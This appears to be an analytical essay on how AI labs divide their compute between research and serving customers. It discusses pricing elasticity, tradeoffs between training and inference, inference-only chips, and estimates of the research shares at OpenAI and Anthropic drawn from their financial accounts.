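A lab with more customers than it can serve can charge more. It then earns more from each chip, so it may be able to keep or even increase its research compute without losing revenue overall. Whether it can depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by one per cent.

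Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 40 of them to serve customers, earning $1 million from each, or $40 million in total. At that price customers would buy 60 units. The lab can raise its price until they want only the 40 units it has set aside for them. It could also move ten of those units to research and raise the price further, until customers want only 30. The table shows its revenue in each case, assuming the elasticity of demand is the same at every price.

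| Price elasticity | Revenue from selling 40 units | Revenue from selling 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $58 million | $56 million |
| 2 | $49 million | $42 million |
| 4 | $44 million | $36 million |

With an elasticity of 1.1, the lab can give research ten more units and lose only about 3 per cent of the revenue it would otherwise earn at the higher price. With an elasticity of 4, giving research those ten units leaves the lab with less revenue than it had before it raised prices.

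Gan cites estimates that put the short-run elasticity of demand for language-model tokens just above 1, which would make raising prices a very effective way to protect research. Gan cautions that customers may respond more strongly over time, as they find alternatives.

Some large customers already limit their bills. R&D World reports that Uber used up a year's AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Walmart has introduced similar caps. When an employee has reached the cap, a higher price means they can buy fewer tokens for the same money. This frees some of the lab's chips but brings in no more revenue from that employee. A senior Uber executive questioned whether the extra tokens were producing features that customers valued, so another price rise might persuade Uber to lower the cap.

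Close rivals are a bigger problem. A lab that raises prices alone may face much more elastic demand than the market as a whole, because its customers can switch to another lab or to open models, which anyone can download and run. Stratechery argues that open models are the labs' main long-run competition because they do not carry the labs' markup. Some developers improve open models through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

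Anthropic cut its prices in September 2026, even though demand had been exceeding its supply. According to Tom's Hardware, its new Opus 5.5 model cost customers about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, because of lower prices and greater efficiency. The efficiency gains probably reduced the compute each task needed, so the price cut may not have taken chips from research. Still, a lab that could raise prices freely would have had little reason to lower them. Competition from OpenAI seems the most likely explanation.

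Pricing power comes largely from having a better model than rivals have. This is another reason to protect research, but it also means a lab with a weak model can do little to protect research by raising prices.

### How long the money lasts

All of these labs had money when they rationed their customers. Anthropic could turn away revenue in the first half of 2026 because investors had just given it tens of billions of dollars. If its cash premium was close to zero, the customers-first view would also have predicted a large research share. Its behaviour is good evidence that it values research highly when it has enough money, but weak evidence of what it would do if it could not pay its bills.

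A lab in serious financial trouble would have to compare how long its cash will last with how long its research will take to bring in revenue. If it has a year's cash and a strong model due in three months, it would be foolish to take chips away from that model to serve a few more customers. But a lab with three months' cash whose next model is a year away needs revenue first, however valuable the research. Its suppliers might agree to wait for payment, since some of them also invest in the labs, but they would probably want to see a promising model first.

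## The view that training and inference stay in balance

Research and serving compete for a lab's chips, but to some extent they can also replace each other. A lab can improve its answers by using more compute to train the model or more compute each time the model answers a question. If a lab can trade one for the other at a reasonable rate, it wastes compute by putting far more into one side. That would be true whether money was plentiful or scarce, so some people expect the two to stay roughly in balance.

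Experiments count as neither training nor inference in this argument, and they cause trouble for it later.

### How labs trade one for the other

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how much training compute can be traded for inference compute with several techniques. The estimates are dated because they predate reasoning models, and some come from board games and image recognition rather than language. They still show how the tradeoff works and its limits.

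A lab can reduce the compute it needs for inference by training a smaller model for longer. A model with N parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, needs about 6ND operations to train on D tokens, and then about 2N operations for each token it processes. The Chinchilla rule, published in 2022, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. Going beyond 20 uses training compute less efficiently, but it lets a smaller model match a larger one. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a lab could cut inference compute about fivefold this way by using about 16 times as much training compute. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on roughly 290 tokens per parameter.

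Pruning also makes a model smaller, but after training. In the method that Villalobos and Atkinson studied, a developer trains a model, deletes the fifth of its parameters with the smallest values, resets the rest to their starting values and trains again. About ten rounds leave a tenth of the parameters. Because each round trains a smaller model, the whole process takes only about 4.5 times as much compute as training once, and the final model needs about a tenth of the compute to run. Villalobos and Atkinson suspected that this estimate was too optimistic, because the largest image models they had data on were probably too big for their training data.

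Repeated sampling does the opposite, using more inference to make up for less training. The model answers the same question many times and the lab keeps the best answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time would solve it 65 per cent of the time if given ten attempts, provided the lab has a way to recognise the right answer.

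How much training inference can replace depends heavily on how easily answers can be checked. Automatic tests can check a program with very little effort, and for such tasks Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a million times more inference could replace a thousand times more training. They had little confidence in this figure because it went far beyond their data. When checking takes a lot of effort and the model can submit only a few answers, extra attempts soon stop helping, and 28 times more inference replaces only about 10 times more training. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a later theoretical paper, reached a similar conclusion about systems in which a second model scores the answers. Extra attempts beat extra training if the scoring is good and the task is fairly easy, but the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

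Game-playing programs can make up for less training by searching through more possible moves before choosing one. In the board game Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson found that search could replace up to about 40 times as much training compute, though the rate varied with the program's strength. As programs approached perfect play, search could no longer replace training, because a program needed plenty of both.

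They expected a typical technique to cut the compute needed for either training or inference by about a factor of ten, while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Combining techniques could increase the savings to a factor of 100 or 1,000, but only if the techniques worked in different ways. For instance, pruning a model and training a smaller one for longer both reduce the number of parameters, so a lab probably gains little by doing both.

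### What reasoning models changed

Villalobos and Atkinson could not estimate a rate for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. In 2023, developers mostly either used it or did not. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made the amount of reasoning adjustable. Reinforcement learning had taught it to use long chains of thought well, so its answers improved when it could write more.

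In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, published in November 2025, Toby Ord used OpenAI's charts to compare how much reasoning models improve with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needed to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference. The results for o1's successor, o3, were consistent with this. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3, which matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens.

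That is a poor rate, but the trade was worthwhile at first because labs were using so little reinforcement learning. Ord gives an example in which a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute for pre-training. The lab uses about 9 per cent more training compute, and its model needs only a third as many tokens for the same quality. When reinforcement learning already uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord read his rates off a few charts of OpenAI models up to GPT-5, so the rates may be different for newer models.

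Pre-training can also reduce the amount of reasoning a model needs. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) compared versions of OLMo-2-32B, an openly available model, saved at different points in its training. The researchers added the word "Wait" to each version's answers to prompt it to keep thinking, and found that versions with more training needed less computing to solve a given number of adversarial maths problems.

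Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied how a lab should train a model that users will sample from repeatedly. They gave large and small models the same training compute and the same compute for answering, so the small models could make more attempts. On a test of predicting missing words, the best model that followed the Chinchilla rule had 455 million parameters and enough compute for about two attempts. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 12 times as much text, had enough for 27. The small model succeeded on 50 per cent of the items and the large one on 27 per cent. Small models with long training also did best on the other seven tests, though every model did very badly on several of them. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the much larger models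 that labs sell.

### Why spending should be comparable

Epoch AI built its argument for balance on the 2023 exchange rates between training and inference compute. It started from an apparent coincidence, that a year of inference at OpenAI took about as much compute as training a model. Sam Altman had claimed that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Labs trained models on around 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference.

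Epoch AI argued that a sensible lab would keep its training and inference compute roughly in balance. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and can cut its inference compute tenfold by using ten times as much for training. It could then use 10 units for each and give users the same quality with 20 units in total instead of 101.

The general rule takes only a few lines. Let *T* be training compute and *I* inference compute, and suppose the quality of the answers stays the same as long as this product does:

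T^a · I^b = constant

The exponents *a* and *b* measure how much quality depends on each kind of compute. The lab wants to reach its chosen quality with the smallest possible total, T + I. If it changes *T* by a small amount dT and *I* by dI, quality stays the same when

a · dT/T + b · dI/I = 0

At the cheapest split, a small change of this kind no longer alters the total, so dT + dI = 0, or dI = −dT. Substituting this into the first equation gives

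a/T = b/I, and therefore T/I = a/b

Training's share of compute is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* equals *b*, ten times as much training cuts the inference compute needed to a tenth, and each should get half the compute. If *a* is half of *b*, the same cut takes 100 times as much training, and the lab should use half as much compute for training as for inference. Ord's rate for reinforcement learning matches this second case, but it doesn't describe training as a whole.

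A lab that wants the best possible quality from a fixed number of chips ends up with the same rule. The table shows what happens when such a lab loses half its chips.

| | Training, 120 units | Inference, 120 units | Training, 60 units | Inference, 60 units | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| a = b/2 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 33% |

The shares of compute for training and inference do not change, because the rule depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. The lab has to give users worse answers or serve fewer of them, but it has no reason to favour training or inference when it makes the cuts.

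Applying the same rule to the published exchange rates gives a sense of how far from half the split could be.

| Trade | Factor in training compute | Factor in inference compute | Training's share under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, longer training | 16 | 5 | 37% |
| Pruning | 4.5 | 10 | 60% |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checks | 10 | 28 | 59% |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checks | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 67% |
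| Search in Hex | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning against longer reasoning | 100 | 10 | 33%, counting only reinforcement learning |

The shares run from about a third to two-thirds, which supports Epoch AI's claim that neither use should be ten times as large as the other. One use would be that much larger only if *a* were at least ten times *b*, or the other way round. But these rates are averages over the whole range of each trade. The rule depends on the rate at a lab's current position in that range, which would be worse for a lab that has already made the easy trades.

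A lab that is already near the balance also gains little by moving closer to it. Suppose *a* equals *b* and a lab with 100 units puts 33 into training and 67 into serving customers. It achieves the same quality as an evenly split fleet of 94 units, so it wastes only about 6 per cent of its compute. With 20 units in training and 80 in serving, the waste is 20 per cent. A lab that badly needed cash could reasonably accept the smaller loss.

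### What the rule leaves out

Epoch AI's argument compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running it, and its largest omission is experiments. Denain and Wu found that final training runs were a minority of research spending at the companies they studied. If a lab used 20 per cent of its compute for final training runs, 20 per cent for serving and 60 per cent for experiments and other research, training and inference would be balanced, but research as a whole would take 80 per cent. A large research share like Anthropic's is therefore consistent with the rule, and an even split between research and serving would not confirm it.

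One could extend the rule by giving experiments their own exponent. Each use would then get a share in proportion to its exponent, and all three would shrink together when the fleet did. But Villalobos and Atkinson didn't measure anything that would give that exponent. Experiments also differ from the other two uses because what a lab learns from them can make several later models better and cheaper to run. So a lab might cut experiments by much more than a third, or not at all, and still follow Epoch AI's rule.

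The shares don't stay constant if the lab must maintain a minimum level of service. Suppose *a* equals *b*, so the lab would normally split its compute evenly, but it must keep 40 units running for customers, perhaps because it has promised large businesses a certain capacity. An even split meets that minimum as long as the fleet has at least 80 units. With 100 units, for example, customers get 50. If the fleet falls to 50, an even split would give them only 25, so the lab has to keep 40 for serving and has 10 left for training, whose share drops from 50 to 20 per cent.

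A minimum for research, like the one Krishna Rao described at Anthropic, does the reverse. If that minimum were also 40 units, a lab whose compute fell to 50 units could not meet both, and the rule would not specify which to break.

The number of users matters too. Villalobos and Atkinson considered a model the size of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with 300 million people each sending it one 1,000-token query a day. It would process about 110 trillion tokens a year. Training it would take about as much compute as processing 10 trillion tokens, so a lab should train a smaller model for longer to reduce the much larger amount of compute used for inference.

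If the lab can freely adjust its training and inference compute, growth in users doesn't change the shares. Suppose the number of users doubles and the lab wants to maintain quality. When *a* equals *b*, the lab uses the least compute by raising both training and inference by about 41 per cent, because the extra training reduces the compute needed for each answer. But the lab has to train the model before the users arrive. If they arrive unexpectedly, it has to serve them with its existing model, so inference compute doubles while training compute stays the same. Training's share then falls from a half to a third until a new model is ready. Epoch AI acknowledges that its argument assumes perfect foresight about demand.

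Timing matters even more to a lab that is short of money. Because training pays off later than serving, a unit of training compute costs such a lab more than a unit of inference compute, even if the chips and the rent are identical. With a cash premium *m* on spending that does not pay for itself immediately, the lab minimises (1 + *m*)·T + I, and the rule becomes

T/I = a / ((1 + m)·b)

If *a* equals *b* and the premium is 1, training's share falls from a half to a third, as research's share did in the customers-first model. The balance is therefore easier to maintain when chips are short than when money is short.

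A lab can also change inference much faster than training. It can shorten its models' chains of thought this week, with some loss of quality, but a smaller and cheaper model needs a new training run. A lab with little cash might put off a run that would lower its costs next year, even though the run is worthwhile under the rule.

Finally, the exchange rate may depend on how much compute the lab has. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studies a simple mathematical model in which some problems are inherently harder than others. More training makes each further attempt at a problem more useful, up to a limit that depends on how many very hard problems there are. The best policy is to train until close to that limit, then spend additional compute on more attempts. In this simple setting, which assumes a perfect checker that recognises every right answer, a lab that lost compute might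 therefore cut inference before training.

The split within training also changes with the compute budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied how a fixed amount of compute was divided between pre-training and reinforcement learning, using models with 20 to 680 million parameters. With a small budget, it was better to put most of the compute into pre-training, because reinforcement learning did little for a model that had learned too little beforehand. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose. These models are tiny by commercial standards, but the result gives reason to doubt that a lab with half the chips would do half as much of everything.

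Epoch AI's biggest doubt about its own argument was that labs might run out of ways to use extra training to reduce the compute each answer needs. This could happen if a lab had already trained small models for a very long time, pruned them and used every other available technique. Demand could then push inference compute far above training compute, and the lab could do nothing about it.

### Whether chips can switch between uses

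Even if a lab knows the best split between training and inference, the location of its chips may prevent it from adopting that split. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that training benefits from having chips together in one data centre, while inference can be spread over many places. A large training cluster can start serving customers when a run ends, but chips scattered over a dozen sites cannot easily do a big pre-training run together. Moving compute from training to customers is therefore easier than moving it back. A lab that gave up its largest cluster to save money might keep plenty of chips for customers and small experiments and still be unable to train its next model on time.

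Some chips are also designed only for inference. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, a chip it designed with the chipmaker Broadcom for running language models. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that the first generation was aimed at inference rather than training, and that OpenAI planned to use it for customer queries later that year. OpenAI expects to keep using chips from Nvidia and others for both training and inference.

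According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), its Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems it was compared with. Shan, Xie and Nanos, who wrote *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed those runs, but all the figures came from OpenAI. They thought Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would be a fairer comparison, since these were already starting to ship while OpenAI still had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. OpenAI also calls Jalapeño "fungible", but it means that the chip is good at both reading a prompt and writing the answer.

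An inference-only chip such as Jalapeño needn't disturb the split between training and inference at first. If 20 of a lab's 100 units of compute are Jalapeños and customers need 50, the Jalapeños can serve customers all day and free other chips for training. A capital shortage could disturb the split. If a lab with 40 units of Jalapeño and 60 of rented Nvidia chips gave up 50 of the rented units to save money, it would have 50 units left, but at most 10 could do pre-training, even if the lab wanted to use 25. The lab's contracts would largely determine which chips it could give up.

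Reinforcement learning makes this limit less strict, because it is largely inference. Inference chips could in principle run the model on its practice tasks while other chips update it. If a hypothetical lab used 50 units of compute for customers and 50 for training, and 20 of the training units went to running the model on practice tasks, inference chips could handle 70 of the 100 units. Labs have said little about how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's original charts for o1 showed no absolute amounts.

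Ord separates inference at deployment, which answers users' questions, from inference during training, which produces material for improving a model. A lab might run a strong model for a long time on hard problems, check its answers and train the next model on the good ones. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used o1 in this way to help make o3. A lab could also repeat the process. It would use long reasoning to get better answers from a model, train a new model to give those answers without it, and start again with the new model.

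Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. It reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 when it didn't, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Most of the inference had gone into training, and the program kept much of the benefit when it played without search. Ord is unsure whether this would work for language models, since no lab had shown that it did. If it does, inference during training could be a better use of scarce chips than inference at deployment, because the lab runs it once and every user benefits. The lab would still have to choose between research and customers, even though the chips would be doing almost the same work for both.

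Customer demand also varies during the day. If customers need 50 units in the afternoon and 25 at night, a lab that keeps enough chips for the afternoon has up to 25 units free at night. It could use them for experiments that can stop and restart, or for practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The research share would then vary by the hour, and the lab could do more research without taking compute from customers.

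How much of this happens is unclear. One contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about technology and China, wondered whether labs ran experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. An unnamed reader replied that labs set each research team's compute in advance, and that the teams queue enough experiments to keep their chips constantly busy. If the reader is right, the split between research and serving changes little from day to day, though managers could still adjust the budgets. But the comment is weak evidence, and Rao's account of Anthropic suggests that at least one lab moves compute on short notice.

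### Where the three views disagree

Labs' past behavior under pressure should help separate the views. If a lab kept or raised its research share while turning customers away, that would count against the view that customers come first, unless the lab had so much money that it didn't need their revenue. Wide swings in the share from year to year would count against a stable balance, although swings in experiments could hide a balance between final training runs and serving.

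The views also differ on whether it matters if a lab is short of capital or short of compute. Under the simple balance rule, the reason a lab has fewer chips doesn't matter. It matters a great deal to someone who expects customers to come first, because only a lab that is short of money values cash so highly. Someone who expects labs to protect research would mainly want to know whether the money will last until the next model is ready.

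They also leave open which research would lose compute. A lab could protect its next final training run and cancel most of its experiments, and anyone counting only final runs would conclude that it had protected research. Another lab could delay the run and continue its experiments. Both might report the same share of compute for research, but they would probably have quite different models two years later.

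## How OpenAI and Anthropic have divided their compute

Outsiders can estimate the split between research and serving customers at only two of the leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. Research accounted for nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and somewhere between half and two-thirds in 2025. Anthropic's research share rose from about half in the first half of 2025 to about two-thirds a year later. Neither lab was short of money in this period.

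### OpenAI since 2024

The usual figures for OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 come from documents that it gave investors in September of that year and that journalists later saw. They list $3 billion for training models, $1.8 billion for inference, and research compute that Epoch AI counted as $2 billion. Epoch AI did not know how OpenAI distinguished training from research, so it combined them into a single $5 billion figure, about 74 per cent of the $6.8 billion total.

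Part of this was a projection, because a quarter of the year remained. Epoch AI thought the total plausible because OpenAI earned about $3.7 billion in 2024 and was losing a lot of money. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would also leave OpenAI with a believable margin of about half its revenue after serving costs.

More solid figures appeared in June 2026, when Zitron (2026) published the main lines of OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. He wrote that the Financial Times had independently verified the documents. His figures match the newspaper's own totals for 2025, which Stan (2026) relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

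| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | 3.5 times | |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | 2.8 times | $6.05 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 2.5 times | $10.59 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 5.2 times | $0.53 billion |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends directly on supplying what it sells, which for a lab is mostly running models for customers. The research line includes salaries as well as chips, so these totals alone don't show how compute was split. The 2024 totals are at least consistent with the investor documents, since $5 billion of research compute fits within the $7.81 billion research total and $1.8 billion of inference fits within the $2.65 billion cost of revenue.

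Epoch AI concluded from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly in 2025. The technology site The Decoder relayed a report, based on OpenAI's internal documents, that inference costs had quadrupled that year. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, the part of revenue left after serving costs, was 33 per cent, below its target of 46 per cent. Quadrupling inference costs from $1.8 billion gives $7.2 billion, or 44 per cent of the $16.3 billion that Epoch AI uses for OpenAI's cloud bill. In a separate analysis of whether GPT-5 covered its costs, Epoch AI used 40 per cent as the inference share.

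OpenAI's audited accounts suggest that research took more than half of its spending on compute. If OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were all for computing, research took about 62 per cent of them, even with the sales and marketing payments counted as serving. For an even split, OpenAI would have had to spend at least $10.59 billion on serving, but its whole cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. The other $3 billion would have to be computing for free users that OpenAI recorded under sales and marketing and bought mostly from other suppliers. That is possible, since sales and marketing spending grew quickly, but a research share of around 60 per cent seems more likely.

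This estimate depends on Zitron's inference that the research payments to Microsoft were for training models, which the accounts do not confirm. In total, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, more than Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's entire cloud bill. Either some of that money bought something other than computing or Epoch AI's total is too low.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. In the first quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion, a gross margin of 39 per cent and an operating loss of $9.3 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026). Its costs therefore totalled $15 billion, including about $3.5 billion for serving and another $2.3 billion for pay in shares. If compute of all kinds cost between $8 billion and $11 billion, which is only a guess, serving took between 32 and 43 per cent of it, leaving at most 57 to 68 per cent for research.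 The research share would be lower if OpenAI's gross margin leaves out the cost of serving free users. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute over the whole year, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and still had more than $73 billion in cash and securities.

### Anthropic's accounts

Before Anthropic published any accounts, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute (60 per cent) and $2.7 billion on inference (40 per cent) in 2025. Gan's figure for paying customers from the October 2026 filing, at most 38 per cent, is close to that estimate. This makes the leaked figures for OpenAI slightly more credible, since many of them came from the same kind of reporting.

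Tom's Hardware took the following half-year figures from the filing or estimated them from it.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) | 2.3 times |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) | 5.4 times |
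| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) | 4.9 times |

The serving figure is a maximum because it is Anthropic's whole cost of revenue, which may include expenses other than compute. The research figure is what remains after subtracting serving and free access, so it is a minimum.

Anthropic spent $6.6 billion more on compute in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. About 71 per cent of the increase went to research and internal use, 21 per cent to paying customers and 8 per cent to free users. If Anthropic had kept its old split, paying customers would have received 44 per cent of the increase.

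Anthropic also reports its revenue per dollar of compute, which rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The denominator includes research, so the ratio isn't a profit margin on serving. It is the product of two numbers:

revenue ÷ all compute = (serving ÷ all compute) × (revenue ÷ serving)

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.50 in the first half of 2025 (0.438 × $1.14) to $1.82 in the first half of 2026 (0.266 × $6.84). In each calculation, the first number is serving's share of compute spending and the second is revenue per dollar spent on serving. Serving's share fell, but each dollar spent on it brought in six times as much revenue. A rise in revenue per compute dollar therefore does not mean that a lab has shifted compute towards its customers.

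Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the filing in November. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts revenue at $16.96 billion, slightly above earlier reports, and compute spending at $9.86 billion. Compute spending rose by about 78 per cent from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter, while revenue rose by 47 per cent, so revenue per compute dollar fell to $1.72. Anthropic blamed the fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. The trend over a full year still looks favourable, since the Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that compute spending grew by 382 per cent, about a third as fast as revenue.

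Citing the Financial Times, the Swedish business site Dagens PS reports in *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026) that only about 25 per cent of Anthropic's compute goes to paying customers. It attributes all the rest to research and training, which ignores free users. If the 25 per cent share held in the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $2.5 billion on compute for paying customers in those three months, slightly more than in the previous six months combined. Its spending on serving them would have risen sharply while the split barely changed.

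### How research grew while customers waited

Anthropic's spending on research grew about twice as fast as its spending on customers, while it said it could not meet demand. This is partly because Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When it ordered many of the chips it used in early 2026, it had far less revenue. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that its compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". When customers arrived faster than expected, Anthropic could not quickly add enough capacity to serve them.

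Advance buying explains why the fleet was too small for everyone, but not why research got most of the new chips. Research could get that share only because Anthropic earned much more from each dollar it spent serving customers. If each dollar of serving had still brought in only $1.14, earning $16.29 billion would have required about $14.3 billion of serving, more than the company's entire compute bill.

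Several things could have raised revenue per serving dollar. Better software and newer chips let a lab answer more requests for the same money. Customers may also have moved to more expensive models or to metered plans. The shortage probably helped too, because a lab that cannot serve everyone can limit usage by the customers who pay least for the compute they use. Anthropic has not published how much each factor contributed, and Tom's Hardware thinks that a lack of supply, as well as efficiency, held serving costs down.

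Price cuts, by contrast, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to a company estimate reported by Sacra.

These gains let Anthropic expand research without shrinking its service, but it could have given paying customers more compute. If they had kept their 44 per cent share, they would have received $3.9 billion of compute in the first half of 2026 instead of $2.4 billion. At the average rate of $6.84 in revenue per dollar of compute, the extra $1.5 billion would have brought in about $10 billion. The customers left waiting were probably less profitable, but even at a quarter of that rate, the extra compute would have brought in more than it cost.

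Research's share of Anthropic's compute rose while revenue grew fourteenfold. This fits poorly with Dario Amodei's account, in which research gets a smaller share when customers want more than the lab expected. Research might have received an even larger share if demand had been weaker, but the filing gives no planned split to compare with the actual one.

It is weaker evidence against the view that a lab short of cash would put customers first, because Anthropic could easily raise money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees.

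### What the accounts leave out

The most obvious problem in comparing the two labs is that Epoch AI's inference estimate for GPT-5 covers both free and paying users, whereas Anthropic's cost of revenue covers only paying ones. With free users included, serving took up to 49 per cent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2025 and up to 34 per cent a year later. That fall is almost as large as the one for paying users alone, but 34 per cent is noticeably higher than the 27 per cent that press reports tend to quote. The adjustment could matter even more for OpenAI, which has around a billion users.

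Internal use causes an error in the other direction. When an Anthropic engineer asks Claude to write code, the chips do the same work they would do for a customer, but the company counts the cost as research. Krishna Rao has said that this computing could earn billions of dollars. If the lost revenue were $5 billion a year, then at $6.84 of revenue per serving dollar, the computing would cost about $0.7 billion, or 4 per cent of Anthropic's annual bill at its first-half rate.

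Internal use may not stay that small. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarises a finding from October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. Three more doublings would take such use from 4 per cent of a lab's compute to 32 per cent. The lab could then report that a larger share of its compute went to research while running no more experiments than before, though it would presumably hope the agents were speeding those experiments up.

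More direct information may come from the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company.

Sales through cloud partners also complicate the comparison. Before 2026, OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, did not pay for the computing when a partner sold its models. This makes OpenAI's serving share for that period look smaller than Anthropic's even if their customers used the same amount of compute.

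Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft's compute for serving OpenAI models was about a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Including it would lower a research share of 74 per cent to 59, and one of 60 per cent to 48. Leaving out Microsoft's compute makes more sense from April 2026, when a new agreement ended OpenAI's share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts.

Anthropic's $2.08 of revenue per compute dollar also includes money that it paid in fees to its cloud partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic records the fees under sales and marketing instead of deducting them from revenue, and they rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier.

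Dollars are also a poor measure of chip-hours when prices change. As an illustration, suppose Anthropic used no short-term compute in the second quarter of 2026, and the $5 billion of short-term compute it bought in the third cost 50 per cent more per chip-hour than its long contracts. Its chip-hours would then have grown by about 47 per cent, while its spending grew by 78 per cent. Revenue also grew by 47 per cent, so revenue per chip-hour would have stayed about the same. Anthropic probably did use some short-term compute in the second quarter, which would make the gap between spending growth and chip-hour growth smaller.

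Price differences could also distort the research share if a lab charged expensive chips to research and cheap ones to other uses, or the reverse. Anthropic may avoid much of this distortion because it runs its capacity as one pool and, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), assigns it wherever it is most productive.

### Why the two research shares moved in opposite directions

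The best estimates cover different periods, which accounts for some of the contrast.

| Period | OpenAI's research share | Anthropic's research share |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 74% | No comparable figure |
| First half of 2025 | No comparable figure | At least 51% |
| 2025 as a whole | 50% to 64% | About 60% |
| Early 2026 | Perhaps 57% to 68% | At least 66% |

In 2025 the two labs may have had nearly the same split, having moved toward it from opposite directions. The figures for early 2026 are too rough to show whether they then diverged. These shares alone give little support to the claim that Anthropic is a research company and OpenAI a consumer business.

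Relative to revenue, Anthropic's growth still required less additional spending on serving than OpenAI's. OpenAI's revenue rose 3.5-fold in 2025 and its cost of revenue 2.8-fold, so most of the extra sales required extra serving. It earned $1.40 in revenue for each dollar of cost of revenue in 2024, $1.74 in 2025 and about $1.64 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figure rose from $1.14 to $6.84 in a year. Part of the gap may be due to accounting, since Anthropic's figure leaves out partner fees and free users. Those omissions could not explain all of it, because Anthropic still kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving, partner fees and marketing.

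OpenAI's experience looks more like the industry's. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that computing was getting cheaper but usage was growing faster, so total spending kept rising.

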